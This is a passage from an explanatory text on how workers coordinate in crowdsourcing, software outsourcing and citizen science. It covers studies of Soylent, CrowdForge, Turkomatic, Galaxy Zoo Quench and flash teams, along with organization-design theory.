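People who share enough common ground can also coordinate without modules or constant conversation. Srikanth and Puranam (2014), in *The Firm as a Coordination System*, call this tacit coordination. Workers may rely on common ground they already have, such as experience from earlier projects or the same coding procedures, or they may watch the work as it changes. If the museum's designers have built several apps together, the screen designer can often predict how the database will record street names. If both can see the current database, the screen designer can check it instead of asking. The coordination is tacit because nobody has to discuss it, even if the procedures are written down.

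Srikanth and Puranam studied 60 projects by interviewing 32 project managers at two large software services firms. The managers tried to divide the code into modules in every project, but this usually wasn't enough because requirements changed and unexpected dependencies appeared. In the 18 projects where everyone worked in one place, people relied on talking face to face, whether or not they had the same employer.

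The projects spread over several locations differed much more. When all the developers worked for one firm, 18 of 22 projects relied mainly on tacit coordination. When they worked for different firms, only 1 of 20 did, and in that project the client had hired many of the supplier's former employees. Of these 20 projects, 19 relied on face-to-face communication, which required travel or staff at the client's site. In this industry, suppliers typically keep 20% to 30% of a project's staff in the client's country, even though wages there are higher. These employees can talk to the client in person and coordinate with their colleagues abroad through shared procedures.

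The counts show how managers coordinated but don't measure how well the projects turned out, and the sample was not representative. An earlier survey of 126 business processes that companies had moved abroad comes closer to measuring performance. In *Coordination in Business Process Offshoring*, Srikanth and Puranam found that dependencies between the work at home and abroad could lower performance, but that dividing the work into modules, ongoing communication and common ground each reduced this effect. They concluded that firms may invest too little in common ground.

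Tacit coordination can still depend on managers. Srikanth and Puranam suggest that separate firms find tacit coordination harder because they lack a shared history and a common authority that can make everyone follow the same procedures. A manager may have to build the common ground before workers can coordinate without frequent instructions.

### Workers without context

Microtask workers, like AI agents that start with separate instructions, may know nothing about each other's work. Mutual adjustment requires a worker who is told of a change to understand what it means for their own piece and be able to check that understanding with whoever told them. This depends on common ground, and building it takes time and a way to talk, so a stranger who works for a minute and leaves cannot do it.

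Suppose the museum pays one online worker to add a button that sorts photographs by street and another to design the form for photograph records. Neither knows that the other job exists. If the form has no space for a street, the button won't work even if both workers follow their instructions. The person who posted the jobs has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and write new instructions. When each job depends on the other, every adjustment has to go through someone who knows about both.

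The museum could give the workers the context instead, but this is only worth the time if each worker stays for many jobs. Suppose the project takes 30 minutes to explain and consists of 100 five-minute jobs. If 100 people each do one job, they spend 50 hours learning about the project and a little over 8 hours working on it. If five people do 20 jobs each, they spend 2.5 hours learning. Those five would still need a way to talk to each other, since the initial explanation will be out of date as soon as the plan changes.

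## Microtask crowds and complex work, 2009 to 2013

In February 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected the descriptions of 13,449 groups of tasks on Mechanical Turk. The most common payment was three cents. A typical task was to identify the objects in a photograph or look up a detail. The workers had no common ground, but they didn't need it for most of these tasks.

Researchers then tried to get the same workers to do more complex jobs, such as editing an essay or writing an article. They kept each task small and used software to pass results from one worker to the next.

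### Why voting worked

Labeling photographs is pooled work, so the requester (the person who posts the tasks) can give each photograph to several workers and count their votes, as astronomers did in Galaxy Zoo.

If each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three workers is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84% and a vote of eleven 92%. The requester can therefore improve accuracy by paying more workers, without finding better ones or managing them. But if a blurred photograph misleads workers so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one worker.

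The requester can't count votes this way when workers rewrite a paragraph, since every version will be different. But if 30% of rewrites are bad and the failures are independent, there is less than a 3% chance that three rewrites are all bad. The requester then only needs to find a good one, which other workers can help do by voting.

### Find, fix and verify

Soylent used this approach for editing. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) estimated that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as they could. One, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, added a single character to correct one misspelled word. Others did too much. A worker who was supposed to reword a phrase replaced "dominant" with a list of ten adjectives, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

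Soylent's designers limited both problems by splitting the editing into three steps. The table shows how it shortened a paragraph.

| Step | Workers | Job | Pay per worker | Average cost per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 6 to 10 | Mark at least one passage that could be shorter | $0.08 | $0.55 |
| Fix | 3 to 5 per passage | Rewrite the marked passage | $0.05 | $0.48 |
| Verify | 3 to 5 per passage | Reject rewrites with bad style or a changed meaning | $0.04 | $0.38 |

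A passage went on to the second step only if at least 20% of the first group had marked it. Workers in the second step could read the whole paragraph but edit only the text around the marked passage. They could not vote on rewrites of that paragraph.

This is a sequential workflow with pooled work inside each step. Separating finding from fixing matters because a lazy worker who does both will choose the easiest error. This separation also lets the software recognize which rewrites address the same passage and offer them to the writer as alternatives.

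Bernstein and colleagues tested the shortening on five texts, from a blog post to a technical paper, and reduced them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. The median work times for the three steps added up to just under two minutes, but workers took 18.5 minutes to accept the tasks. Because of the redundancy, shortening a 272-word blog post involved 158 workers.

In the last step, voters made the wrong decision about 26% of the time. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters rejected 19 of these, but they also rejected 15 grammatical ones. (Bernstein and colleagues print 137 as the total for this calculation, but their percentage matches a total of 126.) Of the 92 rewrites that passed, 18 were ungrammatical, so voting reduced the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20%.

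Proofreading gave better results. In five texts with 49 errors, workers found 33 and the workflow fixed 29 of them. Microsoft Word's checker found only 15, but many of these were errors the workers had missed, so the two together found 40. The four errors that workers found but did not fix were each in a passage with at least one other error. Workers corrected the more noticeable error and stopped.

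### Two cuts that did not match

One of Soylent's mistakes came from a dependency that its workflow didn't cover. A technical paper introduced two parts of a key, a string of bits used to look up data, and gave each part a description followed by a name in parentheses. The workflow treated the two descriptions as separate passages. One worker kept only the description, and another kept only the name. Either cut could have worked if both workers had made it, but neither could predict what the other would do.

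More careful workers would not have solved this. Suppose several passages should follow the same style, two styles are equally good, and a different worker picks one at random for each passage. Two passages will match half the time, three a quarter of the time, and five only one time in 16. Having more people vote on each passage separately doesn't help either, because the winning style may still differ between passages.

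The workers needed one decision that applied to every passage. Somebody could have chosen the style before the work began, one worker could have edited the whole sentence, or a final reader could have compared the two cuts. In coordination theory's terms this was a fit dependency, and in Thompson's terms it was reciprocal interdependence.

Deletions caused a simpler problem. Workers could vote to remove a passage entirely, but nobody then had the job of smoothing the text around the gap, so some sentences ended up with the wrong capital letters or punctuation. This dependency was sequential, and the designers could have handled it by adding another step. (The 2015 reprint that carries Kittur's commentary also mentions a cost to good workers. Someone with the skill to make a large improvement had difficulty doing so in a workflow that allowed only small edits.)

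### An article from 36 small jobs

CrowdForge, a system introduced in 2011, let workers do some of the planning. Its designers drew on Malone and Crowston's coordination theory and on MapReduce, a method for dividing a large calculation among many computers. The system used three kinds of task: partition tasks, in which a worker divided the job into pieces; map tasks, in which other workers did the same kind of work on each piece; and reduce tasks, in which workers combined several results into one.

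To produce a short encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography". Several workers then each submitted one fact for each heading, with a link to its source. Another worker turned the facts for a heading into a paragraph, and the software joined the paragraphs end to end. The requester didn't have to know the sections in advance, but the designers had already decided that the job would go from outline to facts to paragraphs.

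They made five articles this way and also paid eight workers to write a whole article each. A new group of workers rated the articles on five-point scales for use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and personal preference, with fifteen people rating each article.

| | Group articles | Individual articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5 | 8 |
| Average cost or payment | $3.26 | $3.05 |
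| Average length | 658 words | 393 words |
| Average quality | 4.01 | 3.75 |

The group articles also varied less in quality, and their average was close to the 3.95 that raters gave the Simple English Wikipedia entry. The difference between groups and individuals was only borderline significant (p = .05), and 13 articles is a small sample. The comparison kept payment similar but didn't control the amount of work. One person paid $3.05 to research and write an article has little reason to spend long on it, while 36 people may put in more time altogether. The experiment is good evidence that a requester with three dollars should divide this job, but it didn't test whether a well-paid writer would have done better.

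The subject also suited the method, because a paragraph about the city's history makes sense whatever the paragraph about its subway contains. The software could simply join the paragraphs because they were, as the designers described them, relatively independent. With an argument whose third section relied on its second, someone would have had to read both. Even for New York, nothing in the workflow stopped several workers from submitting the same fact. Showing workers the facts already collected might have prevented this, but it would have given each of them more to read and might have led them all in the same direction.

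The outline was the weak point because one worker wrote it and everything else depended on it. In one group article, a bad outline damaged every later step. To test a safeguard, the designers asked 20 workers for outlines of an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then asked 20 other workers to merge three outlines each. When new workers compared the merged outlines with the originals, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time. Seven of the originals won 35% or fewer of their comparisons, while every merged outline won more than 35%.

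The designers concluded that combining several people's work can be more effective than voting. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared merged outlines with all the originals rather than with the winners of a vote. But the three best merged outlines beat the record of the best original, and a vote could only have chosen one of the originals. Merging also let one worker see several answers at once, so that worker did a small part of a manager's job.

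### Turning a research paper into news

To see where the approach would break down, CrowdForge's designers asked the crowd to turn a paper from *Science* into a newspaper story. This was a harder job. The paper reported an experiment in an artificial music market, which showed that social influence helps determine which songs become popular. A worker who saw only one part of the paper might miss its point, but few would read all of it for a small payment.

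This time the designers did most of the planning. They worked with two professional journalists to decide on the parts of a typical science story, including an opening, an account of what the researchers did and found, and quotations. They then built a separate workflow for each part, some of which took several attempts. The process had 31 kinds of subtask, used 262 worker contributions and cost about $100, roughly 30 times as much as an article about New York.

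The first attempt at the opening failed. Workers received the whole paper and had to name the most important thing a general reader should know, which was too much for one task. The designers had more success when they supplied only the paper's abstract, along with an example of another abstract and the opening a journalist had written from it. In effect, they acted as managers who saw that the work was divided wrongly and changed the division. CrowdForge couldn't do that itself. Workers could decide how many pieces a job had, but the system couldn't repeat or add a step unless somebody had specified it.

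Four people rated the results on a seven-point scale: a journalist, the *Science* paper's first author, a graduate student in the field and one of CrowdForge's designers. The 16 openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25. The eight descriptions of the research did worse, with scores between 1.8 and 4.4. Each description still required a worker to read and summarize an entire experiment, and the designers thought a longer or more complex experiment would have caused more trouble.

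The journalist was impressed that 7 of the first 10 openings included the main point about social influence, and thought an editor could work with copy like this. But none of the openings or descriptions mentioned that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular, a finding the raters had treated as important in their discussion. The paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too. The journalist suggested that the workers hadn't necessarily made a mistake, because general readers and researchers care about different things.

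If the journalist was right, better coordination among the workers would not have changed the result, because someone first had to decide whether the story needed that finding. This problem is closer to what Daft and Lengel called equivocality than to missing information, since everyone could agree on what the paper reported and still disagree about what belonged in the news.

### When the crowd makes the plan

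Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2011 and 2012, left more of the planning to workers. A requester described a broad job in ordinary language. A worker who considered the job small enough did it. Otherwise, the worker divided it into smaller jobs, which other workers either did or divided again. Workers then combined the results level by level, back up to the original job.

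Crowds that planned without supervision only partly succeeded. Results improved substantially when the requester could watch the plan develop, change tasks and solutions, and ask for new ones. This fits the idea that workers can divide a job without knowing what it is for. A worker can split "plan my trip" into flights, hotels and sights without knowing that the traveler hates flying. Each further division then builds on the same misunderstanding, and the workers given the smallest pieces have the least information to help them notice it.

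However, the requester's help combined several of a manager's functions. Someone who edits a plan may correct a bad division, notice that two pieces conflict, or realize what they want only after seeing the plan. An overall improvement in quality doesn't show which of these caused it.

### When more editors get in each other's way

Wikipedia's editors could see the whole article, change each other's work and discuss it for months. But the parts of an article can depend heavily on one another, and Kittur, Lee and Kraut pointed out in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that this makes Wikipedia unlike many other cases of collective work. More editors bring more effort and knowledge, but they also need more coordination. Whether adding editors helps an article may therefore depend on how interdependent the work is.

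Suppose, for example, that each editor has ten hours a month, and that when two editors have to coordinate, each spends half an hour of that time on it. If the work needs no coordination, 20 editors can spend 200 hours on the article. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, the 190 pairs use 190 of those hours and leave only 10 for the article. Ten editors would have 55 hours left, so doubling their number would reduce the time spent on the article.

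If the 20 editors coordinate only through one lead editor, they spend 19 hours on coordination and have 181 left for the article, but coordination takes up 9.5 of the lead's ten hours.

Before CrowdForge, research on Wikipedia had found that large groups often succeeded because a small core of leaders did much of the work and organized other people's contributions. This arrangement keeps closely linked decisions among a few people who know the article, while others can still correct spelling or add a reference. CrowdForge's designers thought it would be hard to reproduce on Mechanical Turk, where workers might be unwilling to make the effort to lead and might have no way to influence the others.

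### The case for small tasks

Despite these difficulties, complex work can sometimes be divided finely. CrowdForge's designers also asked workers to compare cars for a suburban family. One worker listed the criteria, such as safety, and another listed the cars. The software combined the two lists into a table, then other workers collected facts for each cell and summarized them in a sentence. This took 54 small tasks and cost $3.70. Nobody produced a similar table alone, even though the designers offered more than the whole group had earned. Hardly any cell depended on another, so dividing the job made it possible without making it much harder to coordinate.

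Small tasks can also help when one person does all of them. In *Break It Down* (2015), Justin Cheng, Jaime Teevan and colleagues compared large and small versions of arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks. People took longer overall with the small versions but produced better work and seemed less affected by interruptions. All three tasks have clear goals and are fairly easy to divide, so the advantage may not carry over to designing an app.

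Some workers can influence each other's choices without a manager. Bernstein (2012), in *Crowd-Powered Systems*, describes a camera called Adrenaline that records a ten-second film and asks a crowd to choose the best moment. When the software detects that several workers are independently looking at the same part of the film, it limits everyone to that part. It repeats this until a single frame remains. In the median case, enough workers arrived 2.6 seconds after the request, and the first agreement took another 4.7 seconds. Each worker's options depend on what the others do, but a fixed rule can coordinate them because everyone is looking for the same thing and agreement is easy to measure.

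Adrenaline also suggests that the delays came from the early systems rather than from small tasks in general. Kittur reported in 2015 that recruitment time had dropped from minutes to seconds per worker, partly because requesters had begun to pay people to wait for work. Faster recruitment would have spared Soylent's users most of their 18.5 minutes of waiting, but it would not have fixed the two cuts that didn't match.

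Employers faced the question of how finely to divide work long before the internet. Ali Alkhatib, Michael Bernstein and Margaret Levi (2017) compared crowd work with piecework, a system common around the start of the twentieth century in which employers paid by the finished item instead of by the hour. They asked how complex such work could become and how far people could divide it. To pay by the piece, an employer must be able to define, count and check the pieces. This is easy for shirt collars or photograph labels but hard for a design whose parts change while people are working on them, because a piece that meets its description can become useless within days.

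### Linked parts and unclear goals

"The task was too complex for a crowd" can describe several problems. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the whole job to one capable worker. If that would solve the problem, the parts probably constrained each other. If the worker would still have to guess what the requester wanted, the goal was unclear. The table applies this test to the failures above.

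| Failure | Dependency | Main cause | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cuts in one sentence clash | Fit, reciprocal | Linked parts | One editor or one style for both |
| A deletion leaves bad punctuation | Sequential | A missing step | Someone smooths the text |
| A bad outline damages an article | Sequential | An unchecked input | Merge several outlines first |
| Workers can't find a paper's main point | None between workers | Too much for one task | Supply the abstract and an example |
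| Openings omit a finding | None between workers | Possibly an unclear goal | Decide who the readers are |

Only the first row clearly involves reciprocal interdependence. The next two rows list problems that a better workflow could solve, and CrowdForge's designers tested a solution to one of them. The problems in the last two would have arisen even if every worker had worked alone.

Goals can also be clear to the requester but not to the worker. Soylent let writers describe any task in their own words, and Bernstein and colleagues tested this with 15 requests. On average, 88% of the workers understood what the writer wanted and made an honest effort, although only about 71% of the results were free of mistakes. Misunderstandings typically occurred when a request had two requirements. For example, some workers who were asked to find a picture and show that its license allowed free use only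 found a picture. Writers avoided this by mentioning the license in the task's title. A clearer instruction was enough, without supervision, because the writers knew what they wanted, but it couldn't have helped a writer who hadn't yet decided what the picture should show.

These classifications are judgments made after the fact, and lack of skill could explain some of the failures. One mistake by Soylent's proofreaders came from not knowing that "GUI" stands for graphical user interface. A direct test would give comparable workers four versions of the same job, with parts that are either separate or closely linked and a goal that is either precise or vague. If linked parts are the main obstacle, a precise goal should help little unless somebody also fits the parts together. If vague goals are the main obstacle, the version with a vague goal should fail even when its parts are separate, until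 somebody decides what the job is for.

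## Knowledge needed to fit work together, 2012 to 2014

Two of Soylent's workers made conflicting cuts to the same sentence because neither could predict what the other would keep. Phanish Puranam, Marlo Raveendran and Thorbjørn Knudsen studied this kind of problem in *Organization design* (2012), a paper with the same main title as Galbraith's book. They called the need to predict another person's actions epistemic interdependence and distinguished it from interdependence between the tasks themselves.

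### Value and prediction

Their definition of task interdependence, as restated in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020), is that two tasks are interdependent if the value of performing each one depends on whether somebody performs the other. If V(a, b) is the value of task a when somebody also does task b, and V(a) is its value when nobody does, then task a depends on task b when V(a, b) and V(a) differ.

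Like Malone and Crowston's dependencies, this relation holds no matter who does the tasks. Raveendran and colleagues add that it can be one-way. For example, a summary of the museum's recordings needs the transcripts, but the transcripts may be worth just as much to the archive without the summary.

Epistemic interdependence exists when a worker can choose well only by predicting what another will do. Either kind of interdependence can occur without the other, as these invented arrangements of the museum's work show.

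| Job | Does one task change the other's value? | Does a worker have to predict the other's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of captions, with separate pay | No | No |
| Two sets of captions, with a bonus only if both are ready on Friday | No | Yes |
| Screens and database, with a complete interface | Yes | No |
| Screens and database, with no interface | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the screens are worthless without a database. But if the interface is complete, the best screen layout is the same however the database designer stores the records. The booklet's translator needs the transcript but doesn't have to predict anything either, because the transcriber has already finished it.

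The second row is less obvious. Suppose two translators write captions for different exhibitions, and each set is worth the same to the museum with or without the other. The museum promises each translator $100 if both sets are ready on Friday, but meeting that deadline requires overtime, for which each would want at least $40. A translator can expect to gain from the overtime only if they think the other is more than 40% likely to finish on time. Each therefore has to predict what the other will do, even though their tasks are separate. If the museum instead paid $100 to each translator who finished on time, each would gain $60 from the overtime whatever the other did.

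Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen emphasize that people whose choices depend on each other may not need to exchange information either. The two Soylent workers, for instance, would have made matching cuts without sending a message if both had followed a rule to keep each item's description and drop its name. They needed predictive knowledge, which the rule would have supplied.

### What the designer has to know

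However, whoever writes the rule needs to know that the two passages belong together. Soylent's designers wrote a single workflow for all texts, so they couldn't have known that a particular paper would introduce two parts of a key in one sentence. That knowledge had to come from someone who could see both passages.

This person needs what organization theorists call architectural knowledge. Carliss Baldwin defined it as "knowledge about the components of a complex system and how they are related". A designer who has enough of it can divide the work so that people rarely have to predict each other's actions. *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* advises manufacturers that they need architectural knowledge as well as standard interfaces to get all the organizational benefits of a modular product.

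Designers can also be wrong about how separable a task is. In laboratory experiments for her doctoral thesis, *The effects of history on organization design*, Raveendran (2013) found that people's perception of a task significantly affected how they divided it. The task's technical properties also mattered. A designer who wrongly believes that two parts are separate may therefore give them to different people.

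Raveendran and colleagues object that organization theory has long assumed a designer who understands the work before it starts. They argue that much work today is too poorly defined for that, because people discover the tasks by doing them. They advise managers of such work to begin by bringing together people with complementary knowledge and giving them a broad common goal. The division of tasks then follows from what those people find out. They admit that their contrast between classic and contemporary organizations is a caricature. Their evidence is a review of 236 articles and several dozen books, which shows where the field's assumptions fail more clearly than it shows that their advice works. They also do not address what happens if nobody in the group has the knowledge that matters most.

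### Four problems of organizing

Online projects seemed to many researchers to need new theories of organization. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, replied that one first has to say exactly what is new about them. They defined an organization as a group of people with a recognizable boundary and a goal to which the members' efforts are supposed to contribute. The members needn't share the goal. Any such group has to solve four problems:

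- Task division: what tasks will achieve the goal?
- Task allocation: who will do each task?
- Rewards: why will people make the effort?
- Information: how will people learn what they need to do their own tasks and coordinate with others?

An organization is new if it solves at least one of these problems in a way that existing organizations with similar goals do not. This means comparing Wikipedia with a traditional encyclopedia, and Linux with software that a company develops in-house. The table compares solutions to the first two problems. The columns on the firm and the open-source project follow descriptions by Puranam and colleagues, and the last column applies their questions to the microtask projects covered earlier.

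| | Software firm | Open-source project | Microtask project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task division | A system architect divides the work | The founder makes a first division, and contributors develop it | The requester or the project's scientists define the task beforehand |
| Task allocation | Managers assign tasks according to skill | Contributors choose tasks | Workers choose tasks on Mechanical Turk, while Galaxy Zoo's software assigns the images |

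Galaxy Zoo's software gives the next image to the next available volunteer who hasn't already seen it. It doesn't need information about volunteers' skills because the astronomers made the task easy enough for anyone who passed the test. A firm can divide its work less evenly because its managers can assign difficult pieces to skilled employees.

Open-source contributors usually know more about their own skills and interests than a manager would, which is an argument for letting them choose their own tasks. But, as with Linux, founders and administrators still reject contributions and influence who may join. Wikipedia is less centralized, since no editor lists the articles to be written and assigns them. As a result, people duplicate each other's work or add false information, and the project relies on knowledgeable users to notice and correct this. Its founder has said he feels compelled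 to step in when content is libelous or malicious.

The Danish hearing-aid company Oticon tried a mixture of these arrangements. A competitor's new technology had reduced Oticon's share of the world market from 14% to 9% in about eighteen months. Around 1989 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, cut the hierarchy from seven layers to two and let employees decide which projects to start or join, as long as they worked on at least two at a time. Top managers still set strategic goals and approved budgets, so employees could choose their own work without having to decide which projects the company should fund.

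The four problems make such comparisons easier, but they can't be used to predict which organizations will succeed. Puranam and colleagues count any arrangement as a solution if people expect it to contribute to the goal, even if it turns out to work poorly. They also treat fitting work together as a matter of rewards and information, so their list has no separate place for someone who judges the quality of the finished pieces, a role that volunteers on a later Galaxy Zoo project turned out to need.

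### Galaxy Zoo Quench

The people who ran Zooniverse, the website that hosts Galaxy Zoo and similar projects, had reason to think that volunteers could do more than classify images. One volunteer had discovered a new kind of astronomical object, now called Hanny's Voorwerp. Others had analyzed project data on their own and posted the results on discussion boards. Giving volunteers a larger part in research was also a way to reward them and to answer the complaint that citizen science is merely unpaid work.

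In 2013 Zooniverse invited volunteers to take part in an entire study, from classifying galaxies to writing a journal article with the project's scientists. The study, Galaxy Zoo Quench, was named after "quenched" galaxies, which have stopped forming stars. Volunteers would compare these with a matched group of galaxies still forming stars, hoping to learn why the quenched ones had stopped. In *Coordinating Advanced Crowd Work*, Crowston, Mitchell and Østerlund reconstructed what happened, mainly from the project's discussion board.

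The plan was for volunteers to finish classifying the galaxies by August 1, 2013, then analyze and discuss the data, and finally help write a four- or five-page article for the letters section of *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*. The classification went much as it had in the original Galaxy Zoo, and volunteers finished it a little late, by the end of August.

The group had to agree on a dataset before anyone could analyze the classifications. The plan hadn't included this work, and it became a large job.

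The first dispute was about how to count votes. For each galaxy, volunteers had chosen between "merging" (with another galaxy), "tidal debris" (material that gravity has pulled out of a galaxy), "both" and "neither". The software used the answer with the most votes. In an example from Crowston and colleagues, 3 volunteers chose "merging", 6 "tidal debris", 2 "both" and 7 "neither". The galaxy counted as "neither", even though 11 of the 18 had seen at least one of the two features.

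The same 18 votes can support different answers, depending on the question.

| Question | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four options has the most votes? | 7 for "neither" | Neither |
| Is the galaxy merging? | 5 yes, 13 no | No |
| Is there tidal debris? | 8 yes, 10 no | No |
| Is there at least one of these features? | 11 yes, 7 no | Yes |

Asking about each feature separately would not have solved the problem, because neither feature has a majority. The project changed its software to add together the votes for the three answers that indicated something interesting. That suits a study looking for unusual galaxies, but it can mark ordinary galaxies as interesting more often, since a volunteer who clicks at random will choose one of those three answers three times in four. Collecting more votes can't settle which method is right, because that depends on what the astronomers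 will do with the result, and somebody has to know that.

The corrections then raised doubts about the data. Different people processed successive versions of the file and introduced errors. For example, each galaxy had an 18-digit identification number, and opening the file in Excel could cut the number short. Labels also differed between versions, which made it hard to tell where some of the data had come from.

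Volunteers also questioned the comparison group. The scientists had picked its 3,002 galaxies without the volunteers' involvement, and some volunteers still had doubts after hearing how the galaxies were chosen. A badly chosen sample could make quenched galaxies look different for reasons unrelated to quenching. Several people proposed rules for including or excluding galaxies, and each rule produced a different sample. The participants don't seem to have agreed on which to use.

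The project had more trouble at the analysis stage. The lead scientist had encouraged volunteers to "have fun and ferret out interesting trends in the data", expecting them to explore separately and then share what they found. Many didn't know how to proceed with such an open task, and volunteers later said the project should have given them more structure. Then the lead scientist became unavailable for a time, and none of the other scientists could take over.

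The volunteers kept working, discussing the data at length and producing various analyses. But they never decided which analyses to include in the article or what story to tell, so they never began writing. In 2014 a volunteer tried to revive the project, and other volunteers and three scientists replied, but the discussion ended without restarting it.

### Why the project failed before the writing

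Crowston and colleagues had expected most of the difficulty to come at the writing stage, because the parts of a scientific article constrain one another closely. The literature review has to support the question in the introduction, the analysis has to answer it, and the sections should sound as if they belong together. Two volunteers might also rewrite the same paragraph in different ways. Others might choose sections they weren't able to write, or promise one and never deliver it.

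The analysis looked much safer. One volunteer could compare the galaxies' colors while another compared their sizes, and neither would have to wait. The volunteers who stayed for this stage seemed to have the necessary skills. The work was close to pooled on Thompson's scale, so it should have needed little coordination.

But the analyses still had to be useful for the article, which coordination theory treats as part of the flow from one activity to the next. Volunteers could do an analysis correctly without knowing whether astronomers would find the result interesting or accept the sample it used. They also didn't know enough astrophysics to divide the whole analysis into suitable questions and combine the answers. Crowston and colleagues note that even advanced graduate students can struggle with such judgments.

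Puranam's theory suggests another way to describe this, although the comparison is an interpretation, since Crowston and colleagues based their analysis on coordination theory. Volunteers running separate analyses had little need to predict each other's actions, but they did need to predict what experienced astronomers would accept. Most could learn this only by asking one. While the lead scientist was there, they could ask. After that, they could still produce analyses but couldn't tell which to keep.

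The case is also relevant to the advice to start with a common goal and let people discover the tasks. The Quench volunteers had a common goal, considerable freedom and a place to talk. The project also had an answer to each of the four problems: the plan divided the work into stages, volunteers chose what to do, they could hope to become coauthors, and they could share information on the discussion board. These arrangements did not give the volunteers the judgment that the astronomers had.

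A single project can't show that missing expertise was the decisive cause, and no similar project with a lead scientist who stayed throughout is available for comparison. The instructions were unusually open, so volunteers might have managed with a list of specific analyses to run, but Crowston and colleagues point out that such a list would have defeated the purpose of letting volunteers make their own discoveries. The group may also have lacked a way to end an argument. Even without expert knowledge, volunteers could have voted on which sample to use, although they might have chosen a biased one.

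Loss of interest seems a weaker explanation, because volunteers kept discussing the project after it had stalled, and one tried to restart it. But only a few had gone on from classification to analysis, so we can't infer from their commitment how a larger group would have behaved. The original prediction about writing also remains untested. If the volunteers had agreed on their results, they might have run into the expected problems when writing the article.

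### Supplying the missing judgment

Choosing volunteers with more expertise might have helped, but it would have gone against the open spirit of citizen science, and suitable people might not have volunteered. Zooniverse could also have trained its existing volunteers, but Crowston and colleagues doubt that this would have worked, because it is easier to teach people to follow a procedure than to teach them what will interest other researchers.

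They recommend that scientists first list all the work a project requires, including steps that experienced researchers take for granted. On Quench, that list would have included choosing a sample and deciding which analyses were worth doing. Scientists should then write down how they judge the results. A rule such as "use only galaxies from the agreed sample" is easy to state and volunteers can check it themselves, but they can't use "find something astronomers will care about" unless they already know what astronomers care about.

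For judgments that nobody can put into a rule, Crowston and colleagues suggest giving volunteers quick feedback on their proposals. They are not sure that feedback alone would have led to a publishable result. Feedback also takes an expert's time. If 20 volunteers each propose three analyses a week and a scientist spends ten minutes on each proposal, the scientist needs ten hours a week. If written criteria help volunteers discard two-thirds of their ideas beforehand, the remaining 20 proposals take three hours and 20 minutes.

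The scientist in this arrangement does only part of a manager's job. Volunteers can choose their own analyses and work at their own pace, and nobody has to supervise their effort. But someone with the right knowledge has to decide which questions are worth asking and which answers the article can use. In the original Galaxy Zoo, astronomers could make most of these judgments beforehand, but on Quench new questions kept coming up as volunteers examined the data, so an astronomer had to remain available. The project might have survived the first scientist's absence if a second had been ready to take over.

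## Flash teams and flash organizations, 2014 to 2017

The volunteers on Galaxy Zoo Quench lacked an astronomer's training, and the project couldn't easily recruit people who had it. But by 2014, a client with money could hire designers, programmers and animators by the hour on online labor markets such as oDesk (later Upwork). In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) used oDesk to assemble flash teams, their term for small, temporary groups of paid experts who follow a workflow managed by software.

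### Linked tasks and handoffs

A flash team's workflow consists of blocks. Each block states what the experts receive, what they should do with it, how long that should take and what they should hand over. One workflow turns a rough sketch into a working web app. A designer makes a mockup from the sketch, and a usability researcher lists its faults. The designer revises the mockup and a programmer builds a prototype. The researcher then tries the prototype on at least three users, and the programmer fixes the problems they had.

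The software, called Foundry, shows everyone a timeline and notifies workers when their block begins. If a block runs late, Foundry prompts for a new estimate, recalculates when the later blocks will start and emails the people affected. In Thompson's terms, this is a plan for sequential interdependence, and Foundry does the scheduling that a manager would otherwise do. People still manage the work inside a block. One member of each block is its "directly responsible individual", who coordinates the others and is responsible for the result. The team that made an animated film also had a director, who worked on the whole project and fired the illustrator after an argument over artistic style.

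Workers can sometimes start a block before the previous one is finished. Suppose the researcher needs two hours to list a mockup's faults and the designer needs four to correct them. If the designer waits for the full list, the two blocks take six hours. If the designer starts on the first few faults after half an hour, they could take four and a half. However, a fault found late could make some of the earlier corrections useless. A team can also hire more people during the work, as one did when it needed a programmer who could connect its app to Facebook.

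In their largest project, Retelny and colleagues combined nine flash teams to build a website for online courses, with three lessons, in 19 hours and 20 minutes of active work for $3,801. The pages had to look alike, which is a fit dependency, so the workflow had the homepage design team pass its visual style to the others as soon as it was ready. Foundry could also search old workflows for a chain of blocks leading from what a client had to what the client wanted. But it matched only labels such as "character art", so a person still had to check that the chain made sense.

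### The comparison with self-managed teams

To test whether the workflow helped, Retelny and colleagues hired 22 experts, randomly divided them into six teams, and gave every team the same sketch of a party-planning app. They asked for a finished app within 13 hours but let teams take longer. Three teams received the workflow. The other three had the same chat window and shared folder, but their timeline showed only one long task, and they had to plan the work themselves.

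| Team | Experts | Hours worked, all members | Time from start to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 4 | 11:02 | 17:16 | $212 |
| Flash | 3 | 13:52 | 24:10 | $365 |
| Flash | 5 | 14:13 | 23:51 | $216 |
| Self-managed | 4 | 14:30 | 37:03 | $322 |
| Self-managed | 3 | 29:20 | 12:24 | $613 |
| Self-managed | 3 | 27:30 | 37:01 | $431 |

The flash teams worked an average of 13 hours and 2 minutes, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-managed teams. Even the slowest flash team needed less time than the fastest self-managed team, but only by 17 minutes. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so if the workflow made no difference, the three flash teams would be the three fastest one time in 20. That gives the reported p-value of 0.05, the lowest this test can give with six teams.

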